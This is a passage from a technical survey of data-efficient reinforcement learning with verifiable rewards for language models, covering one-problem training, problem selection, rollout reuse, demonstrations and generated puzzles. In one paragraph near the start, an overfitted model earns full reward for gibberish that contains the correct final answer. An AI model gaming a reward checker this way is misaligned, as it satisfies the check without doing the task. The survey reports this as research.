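The policy mastered each of the two problems within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving. Its average over the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it was trained on the wind-pressure problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it was trained on the geometry problem.

A policy can keep learning from a problem it has mastered, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the entropy loss, a term in their training objective that pushes the policy to spread its probability over more tokens. The policy then varies its solutions and occasionally fails, so accuracy on the training problem stays slightly below 100%. Each failure leads to an update that discourages whatever the policy tried in that rollout. The researchers suggest that the problem then acts as a check on exploration, because it penalises new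 approaches that break a solution the policy already knows. Without the entropy loss, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it improved scores by 2.3 points on average, and raising the sampling temperature to 1.0 improved them by another 0.8.

Overfitting began only after about 1,400 steps for the wind-pressure problem and 1,800 for the geometry problem. By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the wind-pressure problem were long strings of unrelated words in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. They still earned the full reward because the final answer matched. On test problems, the same model wrote readable solutions and scored 74.0% on MATH500, its best result on that benchmark.

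These runs repeated the problem more than 100 times in their first step, which seems to conflict with the overfitting that Tan and colleagues found at that number of repeats. However, Tan and colleagues compared final results, whereas Wang and colleagues reported the best saved version of the model. The entropy loss that Wang and colleagues used may also have delayed the overfitting.

### Wrong answers and missing rewards

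Wang and colleagues then changed the reference answer and removed parts of the training objective. They ran all these tests on the wind-pressure problem and reported the best MATH500 score from each run.

| What the policy trained on | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| The more accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| The stored answer, using the reward alone | 71.8% |
| A wrong answer that the model never guesses | 64.4% |
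| The entropy loss alone, with no reward | 63.4% |
| A wrong answer that the model does guess, 4 | 57.0% |
| The KL penalty and weight decay, with no reward | 39.0% |

With only one training problem, an error in the stored answer is most dangerous when the model can reproduce it. The slight error made no real difference, because a policy that learns to reach 12.8 practises almost the same steps as one that learns to reach 12.7. The answer 4 did much more harm, because the model already produced it occasionally and training made it do so consistently. An answer that the model never gives produces no rewards, so the policy learns from the entropy loss alone and scores about the same as in the run without any reward.

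Most of the improvement came from the reward. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, and the KL penalty had almost no effect by themselves. The researchers take this as evidence that the improvement was not due to "grokking", because grokking depends heavily on weight decay. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data.

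Training with the entropy loss alone raised the score by 27 points within 20 steps. Further training made the output random, and accuracy soon fell to zero. A few steps with only the entropy loss also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 47.8%.

The researchers also corrupted answers in the pool of 1,209 problems. With 60% of the answers wrong, the average over the six benchmarks fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the wind-pressure problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct answers.

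### How much was format repair

A gain of 27 points without any reward suggests that the original model had an easily fixed fault. The verifier looks for a final answer in a marked box, and only 60% of the original model's responses to MATH500 contained one. To measure the effect of the missing boxes, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the wind-pressure problem with a reward for any answer the verifier could read, right or wrong. The MATH500 score rose to 65.4% and the average over the six benchmarks to 29.2%. By this measure, fixing the format can account for about 80% of the MATH500 gain from training on the single problem and two-thirds of the gain in the six-benchmark average. Training on the pool with the same reward gave similar results.

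Besides teaching the model to put its answers in a box, training taught it to carry solutions through to an answer. The researchers used another model, QwQ-32B, to look for the correct answer anywhere in the response. It found one in 35.8% of the original model's responses, almost exactly the score from the automatic check, so the check had missed few correct answers. The original model often failed to finish, and around 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition.

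Most of the improvement came by step 60, when 97% of responses had a boxed answer and MATH500 accuracy had reached 69.8%. Accuracy then rose to 74.0% while the share of boxed answers fell slightly, so something besides the format was improving. The content of the problem also mattered. When the researchers reduced it to its hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the average was only 30.0%, barely more than with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem leaves more room to explore different lines of reasoning.

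### Other models and other tasks

Most other models gained less from training on one problem than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did, or recovered a smaller share of the gain from training on the full pool. The table gives averages over the same six benchmarks, with the wind-pressure problem used for single-problem training.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
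| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |

Training on one problem gave the two models specialised in mathematics 87% to 95% of the gain from the full pool, and gave the others 59% to 65%. Llama gained little from either one problem or the full pool, and nearly all its runs began to get worse before step 200. The last model in the table had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output (distillation), so it presumably had fewer simple faults to repair. With one problem it started to decline after about 100 steps, but 16 problems kept it improving for longer and brought it to 47.9%.

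Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the main independent test a few months later, in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one or two problems, some selected as Wang and colleagues had done and others drawn at random. They also used logic puzzles from SynLogic, which were very hard for both models, and tasks that require applying an unfamiliar mathematical operation from its definition, which both models handled better.

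| Model and test | Before | One or two problems | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 58.7% to 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, new operations | 27.2% | 60.4% to 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% to 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% to 33.1% | 38.6% |
| Llama, new operations | 60.4% | 69.2% to 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

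The result held for Qwen on mathematics, though the gap between training on one problem and training on the full set was wider than Wang and colleagues had found. It did not hold for Llama on mathematics or for either model on SynLogic. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on a single problem works only where the model is already capable, as measured by pass@k before training. Qwen may have seen some MATH500 problems in pretraining, but the researchers found no sign of this for the new operations, where small-scale training also worked. The selected mathematics problem did little better than the random ones. With random rewards alone, Qwen reached 57.5% on MATH500, only slightly below its weakest single-problem run.

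One of the failures on logic puzzles has a simpler explanation. The models never solved the selected puzzle before training, so every group had zero reward variance. Wu and colleagues then tried two puzzles that Qwen could sometimes solve, one in 1 of 16 attempts and the other in 5 of 16. Both models soon mastered these puzzles and improved on unseen puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

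### What one problem can draw out of a model

A single problem about wind pressure on a sail contains almost no number theory or geometry, yet training on it improved the model's results in both, so the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model. Wang and colleagues found further evidence without any training by putting the problem, along with a solution the model had written itself, into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an example. MATH500 accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the problem.

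Training can bring out abilities a model already has even when the training answers are wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of six problems, rewarding the answers it was most confident in, which were mostly wrong. The model then solved two unseen problems it had previously failed. Two problems are a small test, but these runs could hardly have taught the model any mathematics. They probably made it more consistent in giving the answers it already leaned towards, which helps wherever those answers are right.

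Training on a single problem can't teach a model methods it lacks. The SynLogic results are the clearest evidence, because Qwen did learn those puzzles when it had the full training set. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar limit in very small models trained in an artificial world. Whether they learned a new action depended on how many groups of attempts included a success with it. Below a threshold, training only strengthened existing behavior, and near the threshold the outcome depended on luck. More practice on easier problems doesn't necessarily help with harder ones either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems that a model sometimes answers correctly through poor reasoning, which training on easier problems did not improve.

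Training on a larger set of problems from one subject also does not guarantee improvement in other subjects. After training on the mathematics collection, Tan and colleagues' models did better on other mathematics tests but gained almost nothing in programming or science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

When a developer has very few problems in a subject the model already knows, the evidence best supports training on a small handful rather than one. Three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored within about a point of their full-pool results when trained on sixteen problems. Using so few problems reduces the work of collecting them but not the computation, since the policy still needs hundreds of thousands of rollouts or more.

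## Choosing problems and getting more from each attempt

Training on sixteen problems can come close to training on a thousand, but some problems improve a model more than others, and a developer would like to know which ones in advance. Selecting problems carefully saves data if the developer then needs fewer problems, reference answers or worked solutions. It saves computation if the same data gives the same result with fewer rollouts or less computation per update. Many methods that researchers call data-efficient save only computation, usually because they need a checked answer for every problem before they can identify the useful ones.

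### Scoring problems before training

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, started with 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH. They trained a model on all of them and recorded the average reward for each problem in each pass through the data. They then compared each problem's curve with the average curve for the whole set. Over K passes, the alignment score of problem i is

s_i = 1 − Σ_k (r_i^k − r_avg^k)² / Σ_k (1 − r_avg^k)²

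where r_i^k is the reward for problem i in pass k and r_avg^k is the average over all problems. A problem whose curve matches the average scores 1. A problem that the policy solves every time from the start scores exactly 0, because the two sums are then equal. The score therefore favours problems that the policy learns at about the same pace as the rest of the set. Li and colleagues kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them.

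| Training problems | Number | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.5% |
| Random selection | 1,389 | 49.4% |
| Selected by alignment | 1,389 | 58.1% |
| Full set | 8,523 | 57.0% |

Training on the selected problems worked about as well as training on the full set. The 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. The 8.7-point lead over a random selection is less likely to be.

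Wang and colleagues used a simpler score to rank the 1,209 problems in their pool. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all of them for 500 steps, recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass through the pool, and scored each problem by the variance of those accuracies. A problem whose pass rate climbs from 10% to 90% gets a high score, while one that stays at 50% scores zero, even though it would produce useful groups throughout. Training the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the top 16 problems brought it to an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems and 42.8% for the whole pool, so a ranking from a small model can help with a larger one. But the ranking was a poor predictor of how useful an individual problem would be. Training on the lowest-ranked problem raised the small model's MATH500 score by 36 points, compared with 38 for the highest-ranked, and Wang and colleagues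 caution that their criterion may not be the best.

Both scores require a lot of computation. At the researchers' usual settings, the 500-step scoring run takes about 512,000 rollouts, and it needs a reference answer for every problem in the pool. The developer has to train a model on all the problems before knowing which ones to keep. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that such methods show no clear improvement in overall training efficiency. The methods make more sense if the developer will reuse the selected problems for many later models.

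Newer methods avoid the scoring run. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scores each problem from the beginning of a response. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) uses the model's internal activations during a single rollout. The developer then saves data by obtaining answers only for the chosen problems, so choosing 100 problems out of 10,000 means paying experts for 100 answers.

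*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) selects problems without generating any rollouts. The researchers identified 46 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter for reasoning, and measured how strongly each problem engages them when the model reads it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tenth of problems with the weakest engagement worked best, beating random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks. This is surprising, since one would expect strong engagement to mark good training problems. The researchers conclude that a problem's value depends on the model and the training conditions, so no fixed ranking of problems works in every case.

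Gains of two or three points are also hard to compare across papers because, as *DataFlex-RL* (2026) points out, researchers often change the model, prompt, verifier or rollout budget when they introduce a selection method. It describes a platform that holds the rest of the GRPO recipe fixed and tests each method against uniform sampling.

### Filtering and skipping during training

Once training is under way, the program can check which groups have mixed rewards. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling. The program generates a group of rollouts for each problem, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 512 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem. Dynamic sampling raised the score on the 2024 AIME from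 42% to 50%. The researchers added five changes one at a time, with dynamic sampling last, so its contribution might have been different in another order.

Dynamic sampling goes through the problems faster, because it uses up several to fill one place in the batch. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, 364 groups were useful at the start, so filling each batch would take 2.7 times as many rollouts. Once the policy had improved without making progress on the hard problems, filling a batch would take nearly eight times as many. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long responses determine how long each round of generation takes and because the policy needed fewer steps.

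Zheng and colleagues try to avoid generating the useless groups. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, more than 90% of the problems that produced a zero-variance group in a given pass had already done so in an earlier pass. Their method, GRESO, uses each problem's results from earlier passes to decide whether to skip it.

1. The program draws problems from the pool. If a problem's last z groups all had zero variance, the program skips it with probability 1 − p^z, where p is an exploration probability.
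2. The policy generates a group of rollouts for each remaining problem, and the verifier scores them.
3. The program discards groups without variance and counts the all-correct and all-wrong ones separately.
4. If the batch is not yet full, the program returns to the first step and draws roughly as many problems as it still needs, plus a margin.
5. The program keeps separate values of p for easy and hard problems. It lowers the easy value by one percentage point if at least 8.3% of the groups were all correct, and otherwise raises it by one point. For hard problems the threshold is 16.7% of groups all wrong.
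6. The program updates the policy on the full batch.

With p at 0.5, the program skips a problem half the time after one zero-variance group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. It never excludes a problem permanently, because about 20% of the problems with a history of zero-variance groups became useful again.

| Model | Rollouts, dynamic sampling | Rollouts, GRESO | Training hours | Average accuracy |
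|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.6 million | 3.3 million | 52.6 → 37.9 | 48.4% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 101.9 → 72.7 | 61.0% → 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.1 million | 6.3 million | 178.0 → 88.3 | 57.8% → 57.5% |

GRESO cut computation by up to half without changing accuracy. It works only after the program has seen each problem at least once, and *ThinkPrior* (2026) argues that the computation spent on these first observations should count toward the training budget. Collecting them is quick with 1,000 problems, but a developer with a million may never see the same problem twice.

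Other methods estimate each problem's pass rate and favor problems near the middle of the range. *MMR1* (2025) supports this theoretically by showing that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from a problem is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the model learns little from low-variance problems.

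Yu and colleagues describe several ways to estimate a problem's difficulty. SPEED-RL tries each problem a few times, then uses its remaining attempts on those of moderate difficulty. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of the probability of solving each problem. DOTS measures difficulty on a small reference set and infers the difficulty of other problems from their similarity to it. All three methods shift towards harder problems as the policy improves, which produces a curriculum without anyone ranking the problems by hand.

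### What selection costs on hard problems

The filter shifts training away from hard problems, which made up 40% of the example pool but would supply under 9% of a filtered batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes *DAPO* for this, arguing that when every problem gets the same group size, hard problems are almost certain to drop out and training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. Trial attempts have the same weakness, because four attempts at a problem with a 5% pass rate will all fail about 80% of the time.

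*Reinforce-Ada* proposes giving hard problems more attempts, so that more of their groups contain a success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead keeps *DAPO*'s filter and increases the advantage of the rare correct responses that get through it, so that each one has more influence. GRESO also favours hard problems, with thresholds that allow twice as many all-wrong groups as all-correct ones. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that favouring the most productive data may weaken learning on rare kinds of problem; a benchmark average would barely show such a loss.

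Variance can also come from verifier errors. If the policy always solves a problem but the verifier rejects 2% of correct answers, 15% of groups of eight attempts will have mixed rewards, and the filter will keep them even though they are uninformative.

### Choosing only two problems

Selecting problems by variance is least reliable when the developer keeps only a few. Historical variance measures how much a problem's pass rate changed during an earlier run, so it doesn't predict the results of the next eight rollouts. The policy soon mastered the top-ranked wind-pressure problem, but Wang and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per step, so even a 99% pass rate would leave about ten failures to learn from. At that pass rate, a single group of eight would include a failure only 8% of the time. With two problems and one group for each, many updates depend on one unusual response or provide no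 learning signal.

Pang and colleagues choose problems by their current pass rate and pair a hard one with an easy one. Before training, the policy makes several groups of eight attempts at each candidate problem. They then pick the hard problem with a pass rate closest to 1/8 and the easy one closest to 7/8. The pair is meant to supply rare successes on the hard problem and rare failures on the easy one, which get the largest advantages. Their training method, weighted GRPO, assigns rewards of +1 to correct responses and −λ to wrong ones before computing the advantages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for up to 500 steps.

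| Training problems | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | AMC 2023, pass@64 | MATH500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 21.5% | 94.9% | 45.8% |
| Two with the highest variance | 3.6% | 16.8% | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| Hard and easy pair, ordinary GRPO | 2.9% | 16.3% | 96.6% | 58.3% |
| Hard and easy pair, weighted GRPO | 5.1% | 22.2% | 97.0% | 65.6% |
| Pool of 1,209 | 10.4% | 25.2% | 95.6% | 76.2% |

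The headline result is an AIME pass@8 of 22.2% after training on the pair, compared with 16.8% after training on the high-variance problems. The untrained model scored 21.5%, so the pair's advantage came mostly from avoiding the damage that the high-variance problems did. On MATH500 with a single attempt, training on the high-variance problems gave slightly better results than training on the pair, and training on the full pool scored about ten points higher than either.

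The role of the weighting is also unclear. In the paper's derivation, (1 + λ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels almost exactly, leaving √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response, the same value as in ordinary GRPO. The 5.9-point gap between the two versions on AIME pass@8 may therefore reflect variation between runs or another implementation difference. Pairing doesn't eliminate luck, because at a pass rate of 1/8, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. The pair also stays fixed, so both pass rates drift away from their targets as the policy learns.

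### Reusing attempts

GRPO normally discards its rollouts after each step. That is wasteful for hard problems, where a single success may have taken hundreds of attempts. Replay methods store past rollouts and train on them again. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes one such method, ExGRPO, as mixing new rollouts with stored ones from problems of intermediate difficulty.

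The difficulty is that an older version of the policy wrote the stored text. Averaging over it estimates how well the old policy did, whereas the update should improve the current one. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by

ρ_t = π_now(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_then(y_t | x, y_<t)

If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the policy wrote it and has 0.1 now, it counts half as much. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over the whole response, but the product becomes useless for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% less likely, the response gets a weight of about 0.00004. GRPO and similar methods therefore weight each token separately and clip the ratios. This keeps the update stable but leaves out how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text, so the correction becomes less accurate as the rollouts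 age.

Even in ordinary training, there is a mild mismatch between the policy that generated the rollouts and the policy being trained. *DAPO* splits each set of rollouts across 16 updates, so the policy has changed 15 times by the last one. The mismatch is more serious for rollouts from hundreds of steps ago.

*Prompt replay* (2026) avoids the mismatch by storing only the problems. It puts those with a strong learning signal into a buffer, mixes them with fresh ones and has the current policy attempt them again. This wastes fewer rollouts, but it can't reuse a rare successful one. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* instead reduces the computation needed for updates. Many processors can generate rollouts in parallel, but updates need a lot of memory and communication, so the method generates many rollouts and trains only on the subset with the greatest variance in reward. If four of 64 rollouts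 succeed and the update has room for eight, it would keep the four successes and four of the failures. The method doesn't reduce the number of problems or rollouts required.

A program can also be selective within a response. At most positions in a solution the next token is nearly certain, but at some the policy could go several ways, for example when it decides whether to factorise an equation or substitute a variable. Entropy measures this uncertainty, with the same formula as for right-or-wrong rewards but more possible outcomes:

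H_t = −Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) log₂ π(v | x, y_<t)

with the sum running over all possible next tokens v. It is close to zero if one token is nearly certain, and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. Yu and colleagues describe a method that updates the policy only at high-entropy positions and maintains or even improves performance. The single reward for the response then acts only on the choices that could have changed the outcome.

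The advice isn't settled, however. The same survey lists another method, TR-GRPO, that gives less weight to low-probability tokens, which occur mostly at uncertain positions. Neither method reduces the number of problems or rollouts, since the policy must still generate each full response.

### Demonstrations for problems the policy never solves

None of these methods helps if every attempt fails. The policy then needs information from outside, and the most direct source is a worked solution. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, tested how few solutions are enough. Their method, FEST, uses 128 random problems with worked solutions and about 46,000 problems with only a final answer. The policy trains on the answer-only problems with GRPO. For the other 128, an additional term in the objective compares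 the worked solution y⁺ with the policy's own attempt y⁻:

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), with r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Minimising this loss makes the worked solution more likely and the policy's attempt less likely. The gradient is scaled by σ(β(r⁻ − r⁺)), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy comes to prefer the worked solution. When β is 0.01 and r⁺ exceeds r⁻ by 300, it is about 0.05. Without this decrease, the policy would memorise the 128 worked solutions, because it trains on all of them at each of the 600 steps. A variant, FEST-GRPO, replaces the part of the loss that discourages the policy's own attempts with a GRPO update that uses negative advantages.

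| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the answer-only problems | 39.8% |
| GRPO on those and the 128 problems, without solutions | 40.6% |
| Supervised training on the 128 solutions with fading weight, plus GRPO | 39.9% |
| FEST with the objective above | 42.0% |
| FEST-GRPO | 42.4% |

Two other random sets of 128 solutions gave 41.2% to 41.7%, so the gain over plain GRPO is roughly 1.4 to 2.6 points. Earlier methods for combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning mostly did worse than plain GRPO when they had only 128 solutions, partly because Yan and colleagues had strengthened this baseline by tuning its learning rate. FEST needs fewer demonstrations, which are expensive, but still relies on tens of thousands of checked answers. The researchers tested it mainly on one small model and on mathematics.

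Chen and colleagues use fewer problems and collect more solutions for each. Their method, CoScale-RL, calls a problem unsolvable if the policy's pass rate is below 5%, solvable between 5% and 70%, and solved above that. In each round, the developer adds solutions for the unsolvable problems, many of them written by the stronger model QwQ-32B, and fine-tunes the policy on them. Problems whose pass rate rises above 5% move on to reinforcement learning, and if the policy does not improve on a set of them, the program increases the number of rollouts.

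One experiment compared supervised training on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems with supervised training on 32,000 problems that had one solution each. Accuracy on unseen problems from the same source was 4.3% with several solutions per problem and 2.5% with one, though the single-solution set did better on two smaller competition sets. The full method reached 14.2%, compared with at most 5.8% for other reinforcement learning methods that started from the single-solution model. Fewer problems were enough here, but a stronger model had to solve them.

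### Hints and written feedback

A worked solution can also serve as a hint. The program puts the first part of it in the prompt, and the policy finishes the rest. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the policy gets each one right a quarter of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, so a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. If the hint supplies the first three steps, the pass rate rises to 6.25% and the group's chance of containing a success rises to 40%. As the policy improves, the program can shorten the hint. It eventually has to remove the hint entirely, because practice on the last two steps doesn't teach the first three. Hints require a worked solution for each hard problem, and Yan and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically need many of them.

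Kim and colleagues use the same method in reverse for problems that are too easy. They have the policy continue from the opening of one of its rare wrong attempts, so it must recover from a mistake and the rewards become mixed again.

Written feedback carries more information than a score. A test suite that reports "expected 12, got 11 on an empty list" has located the fault, but the reward reduces this to a zero. Self-distillation is one way to use the full message, and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* belongs to this family. The program shows the model its own attempt twice, once with only the problem and once with extra information f, such as the error message or a correct solution. For each token it computes

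d_t = log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose the policy wrote a plus sign where the solution needed a minus, and that the plus sign had a probability of 0.7 when the policy wrote the attempt but only 0.1 given the feedback. Then d_t is ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ −1.95, and training makes the plus sign less likely at that point. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have a d_t near zero, so the correction applies to the mistake instead of the whole response. The method also works when every attempt in the group has failed.

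This denser signal is less certain than a checked answer. An error message from a test suite records how the program failed, but d_t depends on how the model interprets that message. A weak model may attribute the error to the wrong line, and a critique written by another model may be mistaken. Comparing d_t with the verifier's results on the final answers would reveal some of these errors, if the developer still has the reference answers.

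## Generating new problems with checkable answers

Careful selection gets more out of a fixed collection of problems, but it can't replace the ones a policy has already mastered. A developer can replace those by having a program or another model generate new problems. The questions are relatively easy to write, but each one also needs a reference answer or a verifier, and no team can check hundreds of thousands of those by hand.

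### Why some answers are easy to check

In some domains, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A hard Sudoku may take a person an hour, but a short program can check the completed grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The developer can therefore reliably reward correct solutions to puzzles that the policy can't yet solve.

Other problems are easy for a program but hard for a language model. *RLVE* (2025), which presents 400 hand-built environments, gives the example of sorting a list. A program does this instantly, whereas a model working in text has to keep track of every item. Language models aren't needed for sorting, but practicing it trains the step-by-step reasoning involved.

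A developer can also start from the answer and work backwards. For example, a program can scramble a solved sliding puzzle with legal moves, which guarantees that a solution exists, or insert a bug into working code and keep the original as the correct version.

Whether an answer is easier to check than to find depends on exactly what the question asks. A program can quickly check that a delivery route visits every town, but proving that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. Judging legal advice or an essay takes nearly as much expertise as writing it. Generated problems are therefore plentiful in logic, mathematics and programming, and much rarer in the subjects where developers already pay experts.

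### Puzzles from programs

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 puzzle generators, each with its own verifier, in areas such as algebra, graphs, logic and games. Each generator can produce a practically unlimited number of puzzles, and settings such as the number of nodes in a graph control the difficulty. *Enigmata* (Chen, He et al., 2025) offers 36 types of puzzle, and *SynLogic* (2025) offers 35. *SynLogic* bases its range of difficulty on tests of existing models. At the hardest setting, DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini still solved some puzzles within ten attempts.

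People designed these generators one at a time, which limits their variety. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. The researchers gave the model about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and asked for eight programs per keyword. The model then reviewed the programs and their questions, and revised those that failed. The researchers dropped any program whose puzzles did not become measurably harder as the difficulty setting rose. The remaining 418 programs produced 16,000 training puzzles.

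One of these programs generates puzzles about paths through a grid.

1. The program takes a difficulty level, here 2, adds 2 to get the size of the grid, and fills a 4-by-4 grid with random digits from 1 to 9. In one puzzle the rows are 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2.
2. It inserts the grid into a fixed text that asks for the lowest total cost of a path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down.
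3. The policy works through the puzzle and marks a number as its final answer.
4. The verifier extracts the number, computes the lowest cost itself, and gives a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

A policy that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the smaller number follows 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2 and answers 25, earning no reward. The best path runs down the left side and along the bottom, through 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7 and 2, and adds up to 24. The verifier finds this by computing the lowest total for reaching each of the 16 cells in turn. This grid has only 20 paths. At difficulty 5, the grid is 7 by 7 and has 924 paths, but the verifier needs only 49 short steps. It checks only the final number, so a lucky guess also earns the full reward.

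He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 16,000 puzzles for 400 steps.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of reasoning task) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (harder versions) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The two mathematics results are the better evidence of transfer. The researchers drew many of their keywords from BIG-Bench Hard by showing the model one problem from each of its tasks, so the training material was close to that benchmark. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard also shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt includes three worked examples. On the harder version, a program that always gives each task's most common answer would score 13.1%, only slightly less than the trained model.

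The variety of puzzles mattered more than the number of each kind. With the total held near 16,000 puzzles, training on 400 kinds gave a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 kinds and 71.2% for 25.

He and colleagues also tested whether having a model write checks works better than having it write answers. Training with rewards from model-written verifiers led to a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. The score was 74.9% with reference answers that the model computed by writing and running code, and 68.8% with answers it reasoned out in text. Most of the benefit therefore came from running code, whether the code solved the puzzle or checked it. On the harder benchmark, the three approaches scored within half a point of each other.

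Transfer from Reasoning Gym was uneven. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on ARC puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a pattern of coloured cells. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry together raised the same model's MATH score from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, within the margin of error. Qwen also gained far more than Llama from training on a single problem, so some of its improvement here may again come from abilities it already had.

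Chen and colleagues report that adding Enigmata's generated puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a large reasoning model, improved its results on AIME and on graduate-level science questions.

### Harder versions of existing problems

A model can also rewrite problems that already have trusted answers. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers mathematics questions about images. From 8,072 questions, it selected those Qwen solved in at least 12 of 16 attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each question to require deeper reasoning while keeping the same answer. Gemini received the image and the question but not the answer, which discouraged superficial rewording.

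Wu and colleagues then had the model they meant to train attempt each new question 16 times. They kept a question if the model reached the original answer at least four times, which suggested that the answer still held, and at least two fewer times than it had on the original question, which suggested that the new one was harder. This left 3,380 questions. The average number of successes in 16 attempts fell from 15.1 for the original questions to 6.3 for the new ones.

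Adding the new questions to the full set raised average accuracy across five visual mathematics benchmarks from 57.0% to 58.0%. In experiments with about 4,000 of the original questions, the results depended on the filter.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions only | 56.5% |
| Original questions and filtered new ones | 57.2% |
| Original questions and unfiltered new ones | 55.8% |
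| Original questions and new ones filtered with a different model | 55.7% |
| Filtered new questions in place of their originals | 56.1% |

These differences are small, and for each run Wu and colleagues reported the saved version that scored best on the same five benchmarks. Still, unfiltered questions seem to have done more harm than good.

The researchers call their filter "guaranteed", which is too strong. Suppose rewriting a question changes its correct answer from 7 to 9, and the model answers 9 in 12 attempts and 7 in the other four. The question still passes because the filter ignores answers that don't match the original, and training then rewards the wrong answer, 7.

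### New problems for a model's weak spots

*SwS* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) generates new questions that need new answers, and targets them at whatever the policy has failed to learn.

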